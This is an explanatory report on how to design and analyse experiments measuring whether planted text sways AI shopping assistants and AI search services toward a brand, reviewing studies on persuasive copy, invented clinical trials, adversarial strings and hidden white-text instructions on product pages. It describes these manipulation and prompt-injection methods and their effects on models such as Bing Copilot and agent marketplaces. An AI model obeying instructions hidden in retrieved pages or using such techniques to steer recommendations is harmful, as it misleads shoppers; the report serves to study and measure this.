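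These methods become unreliable with few blocks. GYROval gives about 50 as the usual minimum, and reports that with 11 to 20 blocks, a test designed to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. Replacing the 1.96 in the formula with a larger number from the *t* distribution partly corrects this. For 24 blocks the number is 2.07, which widens the constructed margin from 8.1 to 8.6 points.

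The width of the interval also depends on what the team wants to claim. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. In the constructed example, the margin is about 1.6 points if the team wants to describe only its own 24 blocks, because differences between blocks then add no uncertainty. The margin is 8 points if the team wants to describe how models treat the brand across similar products and languages. Readers will usually assume the broader claim, so the wider interval is safer to report.

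The comparison between two versions can be more precise than either rate alone. If both versions run in every block, the team can subtract one rate from the other within each block and analyse the 24 differences. If models recommend everything in one product type, both rates rise there and the increase cancels out in the subtraction. Miller recommends this kind of pairing for comparing two models on the same questions. If the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

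Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, makes answers more consistent but can distort the rate being measured. A model that recommends a brand 60% of the time at an ordinary setting might recommend it every time at zero. Miller shows that lowering the temperature can also triple the variation between questions. According to NAAIMES, outputs can still differ at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider batches requests.

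### Zeros and near-perfect scores

The usual formula for a margin of error breaks down at the extremes. If a brand gets no recommendations, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the team had proved that recommendations never happen. An exact interval avoids this by asking which true rates could plausibly have produced the result. For zero successes in *n* independent trials, the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is:

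upper limit = 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

In Chu and Hou's tests of competing persuasive texts, the models never recommended an invented product that lacked such a text in the 1,414 trials where a rival had one. The upper confidence limit on the true rate is 0.26%. For perfect scores, subtracting the same formula's result from 1 gives the lower limit. The real brand won all 11 trials in which it got through retrieval, but the lower limit is 71.5%, so "100%" is a much weaker finding than it looks.

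For results near an extreme, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With an observed rate *p* and *z* = 1.96, its ends are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Nine of the ten everyday inventions that Liu and colleagues published left a trace in AI search answers. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval would put the success rate between 71% and 109%, but a rate can't exceed 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 59.6% to 98.2%.

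Both methods assume independent trials, as Chandrahas (2026) points out in *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluation results. Chu and Hou's 1,414 trials came from 24 combinations of model, product type and language. If each combination counts as one observation, the result is 0 out of 24, and the upper limit on the share of similar combinations that would produce such a recommendation is 14%. The 0.26% limit is fair for the prompts they tested, but less so for other products or models.

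The same problem affects the pooled results of Liu and colleagues. They report that 32.4% of 2,100 answers cited their posts, with an interval from 30.4% to 34.4%. But the answers cover only ten topics, and between zero and eight services cited the posts on each. Even if answers on the same topic had a correlation of only 0.05, the margin of error would be nearly 7 percentage points instead of 2. Their interval for the ten topics, 59.6% to 98.2%, is far wider but gives a better idea of what to expect from an eleventh topic.

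### Current guidance on planning and analysis

Official advice on these questions is recent. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft guide, published in January 2026, that includes a section on analysing and reporting results. The NAAIMES guidance followed in July. It mainly covers tests of what models can do and excludes tests of how they tend to behave, which brand experiments resemble more closely. Its statistical advice still applies to brand experiments. It recommends running several trials per question, reporting the uncertainty, and using a power analysis to decide how many questions to ask.

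A power analysis estimates how much data a test needs to detect an effect of a given size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the recommendation rate from 50% to 60%, a team needs about 385 independent answers for each version. If answers within a block have a correlation of 0.2 and the versions aren't paired, the team needs about 8,000 calls per version in blocks of 100, or about 1,080 in blocks of ten.

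NAAIMES also advises against choosing prompts and settings with the same data that supply the final result. If a team tries 20 wordings of a shopping question and keeps the one with the largest effect, that effect will be partly luck. To avoid this, the team can choose the wording with a few product types and measure the effect with others. The guidance describes preregistration (fixing the research plan before collecting data) as best practice. For a brand experiment, the plan should name the main measure and the rules for handling refusals, because both can change the result.

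Testing many texts, models and measures makes chance findings more likely. Chandrahas compared nine models' scores on a test of 14,042 questions, and three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking lost statistical significance after correction for all 36 possible comparisons. *MisleadQA* (2026), a study of how misleading text affects models' answers, addressed this problem by naming two main comparisons, giving them stricter 97.5% intervals, and labelling all other intervals exploratory. A brand experiment could likewise have one main measure, such as the recommendation rate, and use citations and markers as clues to how the text worked.

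## Running the test on text given to the model

In the simplest closed test, researchers put a list of products in the prompt, change the text about one of them and ask the model for a recommendation. They can also place the altered text in a private document collection that the model searches, or in a simulated market where AI agents shop.

### The first catalogue

Kumar and Lakkaraju wrote entries for ten invented coffee machines, each with a description, price, capacity and customer rating. They gave the catalogue to Llama-2, an early open model from Meta, and asked for an affordable machine. Their two targets were ColdBrew Master, a $199 machine that the model almost never recommended, and QuickBrew Express, an $89 machine that usually came second.

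They added a string of word fragments and punctuation, meaningless to a human reader, to a target's entry. An algorithm had adjusted the string, using the model's internal calculations, until the model was likely to begin its list with the target's name. Across 200 evaluations, each machine usually came first when its entry included the string. In one answer the model put ColdBrew Master first and described it as relatively inexpensive, although the catalogue included a French press for $29.

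Those evaluations all listed the products in the same order. When the team shuffled the list, the string improved ColdBrew Master's rank in only about 40% of evaluations and made no difference in nearly all the rest. For QuickBrew Express, it lowered the rank about as often as it raised it. A string the algorithm tuned on shuffled lists worked much better. Without testing on shuffled lists, the team would have greatly overstated how robust the first string was.

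The experiment showed that a seller's own page could control a model's ranking. But the result is a poor guide to ordinary marketing, because no shop would want gibberish on its product page and a simple filter could catch it.

### Persuasion in ordinary language

In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) replaced the gibberish with familiar sales techniques. They reused the invented coffee machines and added lists of ten invented cameras and ten invented books. Marketing experts wrote single sentences to add to a description. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also rewrote whole descriptions, producing about 50 versions per product for each technique. It paraphrased the other nine descriptions so that the target would not stand out by its length or style. The team shuffled the list every time, repeated each experiment 100 times, and let the models recommend any number of products.

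The table shows how the rewritten descriptions changed the coffee machines' recommendation rates. Each range includes only those of the six models with a statistically significant change.

| Technique | Change in recommendation rate (percentage points) | Machines significantly affected, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Social proof (many people buy it) | +9.8 to +20.3 | 0 to 8, depending on the model |
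| Claimed discount | +9.5 to +37.4 | 2 to 9 |
| Authority (experts endorse it) | −20.0 to +15.0 | 0 to 3 |
| Scarcity (few left) | −22.0 to −13.5 | 0 to 6 |
| Exclusivity (only for a select group) | −30.1 to −23.7 | 6 to 10 |

The last column matters because the team averaged only the significant changes. If a text raised one machine's rate by 20 points and the other nine by 2 points each, and only the first change was significant, this method would give 20 points, while the average over all ten machines would be 3.8. The result for exclusivity is convincing because it covers most of the catalogue on every model. The results for authority come from only one to three machines per model and differ in direction.

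Calling a price a discount could affect recommendations more than lowering it. When the team halved a product's price without mentioning the change, Claude 3.7's recommendation rate rose by an average of 1.3 points for the three products with a significant change. When they kept the price the same but described it as a discount, the rate rose by 37.4 points for five coffee machines. Neither telling the models to be unbiased and focus on product features nor turning on Claude 3.7's reasoning mode removed the effects of the sales language.

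The effects were weaker on real Amazon listings for laptops and pet chew toys. Social proof raised Claude 3.5's recommendation rates for three laptops (from 12% to 30%, 2% to 13%, and 12% to 32%), but rates changed for fewer products overall. Chew toy descriptions averaged about 900 characters, compared with 220 for coffee machines, so an added claim made up a smaller share of the text. Many real descriptions also already contained a lot of sales language.

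### What an invented clinical trial is worth

Chu and Hou write that *Bias Beware* found authority to have the strongest effect. Its results don't support that claim, but their own second experiment does for skincare. They showed the models two products with equal specifications, one from a known brand and one from an invented brand, and added a persuasive text only to the invented one. The authority text claimed that dermatologists had helped to develop the product and that a peer-reviewed trial had confirmed its effect. The anchoring text compared the product with more expensive ones, and the loss-aversion text warned of damage to skin without it.

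With no persuasive text, the invented product won about 4% of the time. The table shows how often it won with each text, over 2,267 valid trials. The intervals come from resampling the 24 combinations of model, product type and language.

| Technique | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | All | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 55% | 69% | 99% | 73.3% | 58.9% to 86.7% |
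| Social proof | 7% | 69% | 81% | 50.7% | 33.5% to 67.5% |
| Anchoring | 0% | 34% | 3% | 12.9% | 6.0% to 21.1% |
| Scarcity | 0% | 32% | 1% | 11.6% | 3.8% to 21.0% |
| Loss aversion | 0% | 25% | 2% | 9.6% | 3.6% to 17.2% |

The known brand kept its neutral description throughout, so the invented product always had more text. But length can't explain the result, because the loss-aversion text was the longest of the five and had the least effect. The models apparently responded to what looked like evidence. Sales pressure had almost no effect on Claude and Gemini, but it swayed GPT-4o-mini in a quarter to a third of trials.

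Chu and Hou also tested a milder and a stronger authority text. GPT-4o-mini chose the invented product in 15.0% of trials with the mild text, 68.8% with the medium one and 92.5% with the strong one. Gemini's rate rose from 11.7% to 99.3% and then 100%. Claude's rose from 13.8% to 55.0%, then fell to 8.8%. Adding social proof to the medium authority text also lowered Claude's rate, to 21.2%, and raised GPT-4o-mini's, to 91.2%.

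Claude may have found the strongest claims too good to be true, but the three texts differ in more than strength. The strongest text dropped the trial's sample size and added a university laboratory, a named journal, an award and near-unanimous approval from dermatologists. Any one of these changes could have put Claude off. To measure the effect of strength alone, a team could keep a single claim and vary one number in it, such as the size of the trial.

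### Converting the effect into stars

A win rate of 73.3% is hard to interpret by itself, so Chu and Hou worked out what improvement in a product's rating would have the same effect. In their first experiment, an invented product with the same rating as the known one won 6.0% of the time. It won 64.3% of the time with the smallest rating advantage they tested and 76.7% with the next. Their published thresholds imply that these advantages were 0.1 and 0.2 stars. Since 73.3% lies between the two rates, a straight line between them gives the equivalent:

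0.1 + 0.1 × (73.3 − 64.3) ÷ (76.7 − 64.3) ≈ 0.17 stars

By the same method, the authority text was worth as much as a 15.3% price cut or having 1.92 times as many reviews. Social proof was worth 0.08 stars, and each of the three kinds of sales pressure was worth about 0.01 stars.

The estimate of +0.17 stars is very uncertain. The lower end of the interval, 58.9%, converts to about 0.09 stars. The upper end, 86.7%, has no star equivalent, because even the largest rating advantages left the invented product at about 75% to 77%.

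The models also differed so much that the 0.17 average describes neither GPT-4o-mini nor Claude. GPT-4o-mini chose the invented product 92% of the time when it had a 0.1-star advantage and 69% of the time with the authority text, so the text was worth less than 0.1 stars. Claude's rate levelled off at 42.5% however much better the invented product's rating was, but reached 55% with the authority text, so the invented trial was worth more to Claude than any rating advantage in the experiment.

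The rating equivalent of a text also depends heavily on the products. Filandrianos and colleagues estimated that social proof offset a rating deficit of 0.27 stars, more than three times Chu and Hou's figure. Their study used different models from Chu and Hou's, and none of its invented products competed with a famous brand. Anyone using such a conversion should measure the rating curve and the effect of the text on the same model and catalogue.

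### When several brands make the same claim

In their third experiment, Chu and Hou again used lists of ten products, one known and nine invented. They added the medium authority text to none, one, three, six or all nine of the invented brands' descriptions and kept the known brand's description neutral. Invented brands without the text never won, so whenever the known brand lost, a brand with the text won. The last column divides those wins equally among the brands with the text.

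| Invented brands with the claim | Known brand wins: Claude | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini | All | Average share per brand with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |
| 1 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 14.3% | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 71.9% | 21.9% | 71.9% | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 89.4% | 46.9% | 91.2% | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 99.4% | 96.2% | 84.9% | 93.8% | 0.7% |

In the bottom row, with nine claims, the known brand was the only product without a clinical trial behind it, yet it won 93.8% of the time. If the models had treated the trial as evidence of quality, the known brand should have done worst here. Chu and Hou's explanation is that a claim works by setting a product apart, and that models fall back on the familiar name once all the rivals look alike. But the claims also shared a template, and a model might well discount a trial described in the same words for nine products.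 Wording each brand's claim differently would help separate these explanations.

Chu and Hou compare the result to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all end up worse off than if nobody had. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because the invented brands won nothing when no brand made a claim and 0.7% each when all nine did. That left them slightly better off, unless making the claim cost more than the gain was worth.

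For the same reason, the experiment can't show that a brand loses recommendations by having no claim when a rival has one. Chu and Hou stress that invented brands without a claim got no recommendations once a rival had one, but those brands got none before either. Researchers need a list on which an unknown brand without a claim is sometimes recommended to measure such a loss, for example one with ten invented brands and no famous one.

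### One sentence in one article

The experiments so far always give the model the altered text, so they don't test retrieval. Text that persuades a model may not help a search system find it. In a small test by Chu and Hou, a simple retrieval step included the brand with the authority text among its top five products 52.2% of the time, slightly less than the 54.9% expected by chance. When the step passed on all ten products, the same brand won 81% of the time.

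Kriplani and Wang measured both stages on a larger scale. They collected 1,000 informational articles on 12 subjects, from finance to parenting, and left out product round-ups and obviously promotional pages. They paired each article with two of their 60 invented brands, one from the article's field and one from another. AI agents then chose a sentence, rewrote it to mention the brand once, and checked that the result did not read like an advert.

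The team divided the articles into short passages and replaced the original article in the collection with the altered one. For each question, a retrieval system picked ten passages and a model wrote an answer from them. The questions included narrow ones written from the original article and broad ones about its general field, and none named the brand. The table gives the results for GPT-5-mini, the model that mentioned the brands most.

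| Question and brand | System retrieved the altered passage | Answer named the brand once retrieved | Answer named the brand, overall | Answer recommended the brand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, same field | 82.2% | 75.9% | 62.7% | 45.3% |
| Narrow, other field | 76.1% | 71.3% | 56.4% | 33.5% |
| Broad, same field | 48.0% | 66.8% | 35.3% | 24.6% |
| Broad, other field | 45.3% | 62.6% | 29.5% | 17.5% |

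One passage in the paper swaps the two retrieval figures for narrow questions. This report follows the order in the paper's results table, which matches its introduction.

Broad questions mainly reduced retrieval. For brands from the article's own field, the retrieval rate fell from 82.2% to 48.0%, while the rate at which GPT-5-mini mentioned the brand after retrieval fell only from 75.9% to 66.8%. A broad question matches many articles, so the altered article is less likely to be retrieved.

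A sentence written in a single step also worked, though less well than one written with the full procedure. GPT-5-mini named the brand in 44.2% of answers to narrow questions with the single-step version, against 62.7% with the full procedure. The system retrieved the single-step version 64.7% of the time, and the model named the brand in 66.7% of those cases. Retrieval accounts for roughly two-thirds of the improvement when the rates at the two stages are multiplied.

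The full procedure also made the sentences less conspicuous. Eight human judges found the text promotional in 57% of judgments for the single-step version and 31% for the full procedure. They found the paragraphs natural in 74% and 82% of judgments, respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Simulated markets

An AI agent can also act on its recommendation and buy something, which gives researchers a more practical outcome to measure. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which the customers and businesses are AI agents. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. The businesses are Mexican restaurants in one set of experiments and building contractors in another. A customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives offers and pays for one.

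Because the team invented the customers' needs too, it could calculate how good each purchase was:

benefit = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the business provides everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The team set the value at twice the average price of the requested items. If a customer wants a meal that costs $20 on average, from a restaurant with live music, the value is $40. A restaurant that has both and charges $18 leaves the customer $22 better off, while one that charges $18 but has no music leaves the customer $18 worse off. Researchers can therefore see whether a text that moved a brand up the list also left the customer worse off, which a catalogue test doesn't show.

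To test whether the models could be manipulated, the team added fake credentials, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors or hidden instructions to a business's description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of it, although strong hidden instructions got a restaurant an average of 1.6 out of 3 payments from Gemini's agents. GPT-4o and two small open models were much easier to manipulate, and hidden instructions often got the business all of their payments.

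Fake credentials had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash in this market, yet the newer Gemini 3 Flash chose Chu and Hou's invented product 99% of the time because of a fake trial. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. Customers in the market wanted particular dishes and facilities, and their agents could ask a restaurant whether it had them. Chu and Hou's products were identical in everything the model could check, so it could choose only by the name and the false claim.

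Agents in the market also showed a bias that a list of products can't reveal: they accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, and almost never the third. Most of the stronger models showed no such preference for the first business in a list of search results. If an invented restaurant with a persuasive description also replies faster, agents may choose it only because its offer arrived first, so experimenters need to control the order of offers as well as the order of the list.

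When the team gave agents 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. The team suspects that agents with more results contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them.

Two shopping tests reported in November 2026 looked at bargains rather than brands, but they point to similar problems. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a simulated shop in which Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight models. The agents were less likely to find the lowest unit price when their instructions were vague and inspecting a product carried an artificial cost. An agent that doesn't open a product page can't respond to the text on it, so this cost could easily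 change the measured effect of a planted claim.

In *AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) had nine models do Christmas shopping 6,156 times. Only Claude Opus never bought the fake deal, so the overall 37% depends on which models were tested, as Chu and Hou's 73.3% does.

### Forced choices

The models Chu and Hou tested had to pick a product. They could not reject all the options, ask a question or suggest something else, as a shopping assistant might when it has no information about one of the brands. The prompt for pairs also told the models to base their choice on the description, price, rating and number of reviews. That draws attention to the description, which contained the false claim, and away from the brand name. The prompt for ten products had no such instruction, and the models still chose the product with a single false claim 80.2% of the time,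 so the wording can't account for the whole effect, though it could still have affected its size.

The format can even reverse a secondary result. Persuasive texts worked less well in Chinese than in English with two products, but better with ten, when the known brand won 57.7% of the time in Chinese and 63.9% in English. This comparison mixes language with location, because the imaginary customer, a 25-year-old programmer with oily skin, lived in California in the English prompts and in Shanghai in the Chinese ones.

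Researchers can reduce these problems by adding "none of these" as an option and by asking some questions with no fixed number of answers, as Filandrianos and colleagues did. This makes grading harder, but it shows how often the model recommends the brand when it isn't forced to choose.

### Unrealistic lists

Giving products equal specifications isolates the effect of a name or a claim, but it makes the catalogue unrealistic. Every skincare product in Chu and Hou's experiment had 5,000 reviews, even those from nine unknown brands. A real newcomer would have fewer reviews and probably a different price, and these differences affect the models' choices more than the name does. An effect measured between otherwise identical products is therefore probably close to the largest a seller could achieve.

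Broad questions have a similar effect. In early trials, Filandrianos and colleagues found that a condition such as "under $200" led the models to filter and sort products almost entirely by price. They therefore used only open requests, and they acknowledge that persuasive language matters less when users are specific. A team that wants to estimate the effect on real shoppers should include some requests with a budget or a required feature, even if this makes the measured effect smaller.

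### A collection that already contains the text

Kumar and Lakkaraju assumed that the target's page always reached the model. Kriplani and Wang tested retrieval, but they put the altered article in the collection themselves. The collection held only 1,000 articles, and they wrote each narrow question from the article they wanted the system to find. On the web, the article would compete with far more pages on the same subject, and a search service might never index it.

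The measured rates therefore apply only after an earlier step has succeeded:

overall mention rate = chance of entering the collection × retrieval rate × mention rate given retrieval

If a search service indexed one in five such articles, the 62.7% mention rate would fall to 12.5%, even if the other two rates stayed the same. The retrieval rate would probably fall as well. Researchers can estimate part of that drop in a closed test by adding thousands of competing articles to the collection and repeating the questions. They can't estimate the share of articles indexed this way, because it depends on how a particular service crawls the web and which sites it treats as reliable.

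## Running the test on the live web

Only a live-web test can measure whether a service finds a page and selects it as a source, which closed tests leave out. The service first has to crawl the page, meaning its software visits the page and stores a copy. It then has to choose the page over others on the same subject. Both steps can take days or weeks, so a live-web test also measures delay.

On the live web, researchers control almost nothing except their own text. Other people publish competing pages during the test, and companies change their models and search systems without notice, so nobody can repeat the test later under the same conditions. Liu and colleagues, who ran theirs in March and April 2026, expect their exact percentages to drift as the services change. Researchers also can't stop strangers from reading the page or receiving an answer based on it.

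### Telling the service where to look

Nestaas and colleagues gave up some realism to keep control. They filled 50 pages of their own website with invented products, including cameras, and asked Bing Copilot to compare the cameras with real ones from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended the invented camera in 34.0% of answers and the real one in 57.9%. The team then added instructions for the model to the invented camera's page. In one version, they used tiny white text that visitors wouldn't notice to tell the model to mention no other product. Bing then recommended the invented camera in 59.4% of answers. The real camera's rate stayed at 57.9%, which was possible because an answer could recommend more than one camera.

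In another comparison, Bing had two similar invented cameras to choose from. Without an instruction on camera A's page, it always recommended both, so its rate of recommending A could not rise. With the instruction, Bing was 2.5 times as likely to recommend A as B, because it recommended B less often. A team that recorded only A's recommendation rate could have missed the effect.

The researchers also gave Bing and Perplexity four competing products and varied how many of the products' pages contained an instruction. Adding an instruction to a product's page helped that product no matter how many rivals already had one, but all four products did worse when every page had an instruction than when none did. This is a real prisoner's dilemma, unlike Chu and Hou's result with nine identical clinical trials.

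The questions in these tests named the website, so the services did not have to choose their sources. The team also ran one test in which they did, using two real pages about its own laboratory that already ranked in the top five search results for the laboratory's web address. It gave the lower-ranked page a footnote claiming that the page was the only reliable source on the laboratory's work. GPT-4o and Perplexity repeated the claim, and Bing and Perplexity often left out the laboratory's main site. This shows that the services can select a manipulated page on their own, at least for a subject that few other pages cover.

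The team reported its findings to the companies in March 2024, and Microsoft then added protections. Anyone who runs the camera test on Bing now is testing a different system, so failing to reproduce the 59.4% wouldn't show that the original figure was wrong.

### From publication to citation

Liu and colleagues let the services find the pages themselves. To learn which websites each service tends to use, they first asked ten services 120 questions and recorded 17,211 citations. Wenxin, from the Chinese company Baidu, gave 70.8% of its citations to 20 domains, while DeepSeek gave 20.5%. For each service, the team then picked the most-cited website where it could publish as an ordinary user. Some services had the same top website, so the team ended up with nine.

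The team wrote about three topics: an engineering concept called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, the invented split keyboard, and whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. After its checks found no prior knowledge, it published one article per topic on each website, 27 in all. Then, for a week, it asked every service five questions per topic, in the same window each day and with memory features off where possible. The questions about the concept moved from definitions to comparisons, and those about the keyboard from whether it suited a given user to whether to buy it.

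The table counts a service's answers on a topic from the day it first cited one of the articles.

| Topic | Services that cited an article | Cite rate after first citation | 95% interval | Marker appearance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% (129 of 205) | 56.1% to 69.2% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% (31 of 85) | 27.0% to 47.1% | 4.7% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% (16 of 85) | 11.9% to 28.4% | 3.5% |

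Counting this way inflates the rates, because the first day counted always includes at least one citation. Tencent's assistant Yuanbao has a cite rate of 100% for the concept because it first cited an article on the last day of the week and did so in all five answers that day. With only five answers counted, its rate could not have been below 20%.

The rates over the whole week are much lower. The team planned 350 answers per topic (five questions to ten services on each of seven days) and collected 1,004 of the 1,050 planned across the three topics. The articles appeared as sources in about 37% of the planned answers on the concept, 9% on the keyboard and 5% on the opinion topic. These are the relevant figures for a company that wants to know what one week of publishing would achieve.

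Citations are also a poor guide to what readers learn. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, cited the keyboard articles in 20 of 35 answers, more than any other service, but only one of the 35 contained a marker, meaning a claim distinctive to the planted articles. For the concept, Grok cited an article in 30 of 32 answers but included a marker in 17.

The marker lists included the invented names, so an answer that repeated a name only to say it was unfamiliar would contain a marker. The team counted a marker only when they could trace it to the articles, but choosing markers that never appear in the questions is simpler.

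Doubao cited the concept within a day, while ChatGPT and Wenxin took three to five days. Qwen never cited it, but it cited the articles on both other topics on the first day, so the cause can't have been a general inability to find new pages.

### Ten more inventions

The team then tested the ten everyday inventions, using only three websites, one post per invention on each site, and three questions a day. The inventions did well, except for the aroma storage box, whose name the services apparently garbled. Across all ten, 32.4% of answers cited a post, and 28.8% contained a marker.

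Those two figures are surprisingly close, given how rarely the keyboard's markers appeared. The soymilk stall, for example, had citations in 35.2% of answers and markers in 30.5%, so invented products evidently don't all have low uptake. The choice of markers may explain part of the difference. The stall's markers included its price and opening hours, which almost any description of a soymilk stall would mention. The keyboard's included a benchmark report's reference number and an error rate per thousand keystrokes, which a model can easily leave out. A team can test this explanation by planting both ordinary and obscure details.

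The ten inventions are a useful replication, but the team published them on the three websites that had worked best in its first experiment, so the results reflect favourable conditions. In a separate comparison, the team placed matched articles about obscure places on websites that the services cited often and on ones they rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited website appeared in the answers first. Forty posts on one self-hosted site produced no citation within a week.

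### Why the concept did better

The drop from 62.9% for the concept to 36.4% for the keyboard and 18.8% for the opinion topic seems to be an effect of competition. Nobody else had written about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, but the web has plenty about keyboards and even more about AI and programming jobs. Liu and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but don't settle on one cause, because the subject, the amount of competing material and the purpose of the questions all changed together. A service might be more likely to search the web when asked to define an unfamiliar term than when asked for advice on buying a keyboard, even if the two had equally little competition.

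A team could separate these explanations by asking several kinds of question about the same product. If "What is the Polar Coordinate keyboard?" produced far more citations than "Which keyboard should I buy for sore wrists?", the difference would be due to the question, since the product and the articles would be the same. To measure the effect of competition, the team could ask only buying questions and compare invented products in categories with many existing reviews to those in categories with few.

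The before-and-after design works well for an invented name, because a name that nobody has used before is unlikely to appear in answers without the articles. It works less well for measuring what happens to real competitors. Suppose a real keyboard's recommendation rate falls from 40% to 30% in the week after publication. The article may have displaced it, or the service may have switched to a different model. One solution is to prepare two invented products in different categories and publish the second a few weeks after the first. If the rate for a comparable real brand in the second category falls from 40% to 34% before anything about that category goes online, the estimated effect of the first article is:

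(30 − 40) − (34 − 40) = −4 percentage points

This assumes that the change in the service affected both categories equally. With several categories and randomly chosen publication dates, the estimate would depend less on that assumption.

### Four accounts of one company

Makosiewicz used the live web to test what AI products do when sources disagree. Makosiewicz took about an hour to build a website for Xarumei, the invented paperweight maker, with AI-generated text and pictures. In the first round, this site was the only planted source. ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-5 each handled 53 or 54 of the 56 questions correctly. Gemini and Google's AI Mode often refused to treat the company as real, although Google and Bing had indexed its site a couple of weeks earlier. Claude never used the site and kept replying that the brand did not exist.

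Makosiewicz then added an official FAQ to the Xarumei site and, at the same time, published three other pages with conflicting stories about the company. In the FAQ, the company denied various rumours and declined to give details such as sales figures. The other pages were a flattering blog post, a forum discussion with a supposed insider, and an "investigation" that corrected some of the invented claims and introduced new ones.

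With the same 56 questions, five of the eight products (Gemini, AI Mode, Grok, Perplexity and Copilot) relied more on the investigation than on the official page. Gemini, for example, correctly rejected Nova City as fictional, but then placed the workshop in an industrial district of Portland, as the investigation had. The two versions of ChatGPT cited the official page in 84% of their answers, and Claude still found nothing.

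Makosiewicz concluded that the most detailed story wins in AI search, even if it is false. The article calls Perplexity and Grok "fully manipulated", but it reports that models like Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted claims only about 37% to 39% of the time. If Makosiewicz asked each of the 56 questions once, that is 21 or 22 answers per model. The rate for both versions of ChatGPT was under 7%, or at most three answers each.

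Claude's answer that Xarumei doesn't exist could mean either that it found a page about the brand and rejected it or that it never saw one. Makosiewicz queried every product except AI Mode through its API, which may search the web differently from the consumer version. Recording the search queries and retrieved pages, where a service shows them, would distinguish the two cases.

### Was there any truth to prefer?

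Roger Montti argues in Search Engine Journal's *Ahrefs Tested AI Misinformation, But Proved Something Else* that the test has nothing to do with truth and lies. A real brand has years of reviews, links and mentions that show which website belongs to it. Xarumei had none, so in his view its own site was no more authoritative than the other three. He also counts 49 leading questions among the 56, such as one asking for the defect rate of the company's glass paperweights. The planted stories contained details that suited such questions, while the company mostly refused to give any on its official page.

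The objection goes too far as a claim about truth. No company called Xarumei employed nine people in Portland, so an answer that included this claim was wrong. A model could have answered correctly that the sources conflict and that nothing independent confirms the company exists. Gemini had given much the same answer before the stories went online. It was also possible to identify the official page. Its web address matched the brand's name, and ChatGPT cited it as the company's own.

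The objection does hold for the comparison between official and unofficial sources. The official page was also made up, since it described a working company with customers and products. A model that preferred it would have followed the brand's website more closely without being any more accurate. The same planted stories might have much less effect for a real company with an established record, and this test can't show how much less.

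Montti's point about detail undermines the conclusion even more. The unofficial pages gave names and numbers that the official page withheld, so the test can't separate a preference for detail from a preference for independent sources. The table shows the four combinations of source and detail needed to separate them.

| | Official page gives details | Official page withholds them |
|---|---|---|
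| **Other pages give details** | Not tested | Tested |
| **Other pages withhold them** | Not tested | Not tested |

If models still chose the outside investigation when the official page gave equally specific answers, detail could not explain the result. The investigation also corrected other pages, which may have made it look trustworthy, so a careful test would vary those corrections separately. Since the official answers and the false stories appeared together, nobody can tell how models would have used the official answers alone.

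Montti describes the other seven questions as requests to verify facts, and these are worth analysing separately. One asks whether it is still true that Xarumei faces a lawsuit. This question also contains a rumour, but its phrasing makes the rumour easy to reject. A better set would ask about the same fact in a neutral form ("Has Xarumei faced any lawsuits?") and a leading form ("How is Xarumei handling its lawsuit?"). Comparing the error rates for the two forms would show how much of the error comes from the wording.

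### Morrowen and the two questions

The marketer Deana Burke ran a test that produced far bolder headlines from less evidence. According to *Into ChatGPT’s Product Recommendations with 11 Dollars and an Hour of Work*, Burke bought a web address for $11.25 on July 2, 2026, and built a three-page site for Morrowen, an invented deodorant for sensitive skin. Burke also published one launch post under the brand's name, used no fake reviews, and left everything alone for 30 days.

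Dataiads, a company that sells product-data services to online shops, gives the fuller account. Before the launch, Burke had sent about 8,700 requests for shopping advice to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The real brand Native appeared in 81% of the answers about natural deodorant. After the launch, Morrowen first appeared in ChatGPT's answers on about day 21. At the end of the month, with web search on, Morrowen came first in all four of ChatGPT's answers, in one case directly above a clinically tested brand.

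Those four answers came from two questions, both about skin that reacts to ingredients such as baking soda and magnesium. Morrowen's site had a page comparing those ingredients. The brand did not appear in any answers to 13 broader questions, such as requests for the best deodorant. Native was still the first brand named in 99 of 180 answers. Claude and Gemini never mentioned Morrowen, and neither did ChatGPT with web search off.

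The large baseline doesn't make the main result more precise. Four successes out of four give a 95% interval from 39.8% to 100%, assuming independent answers. If the two answers to each question count as one observation, the result is two out of two, and the lower limit falls to 15.8%. As Dataiads points out, results from one account may also depend on its history and memory settings.

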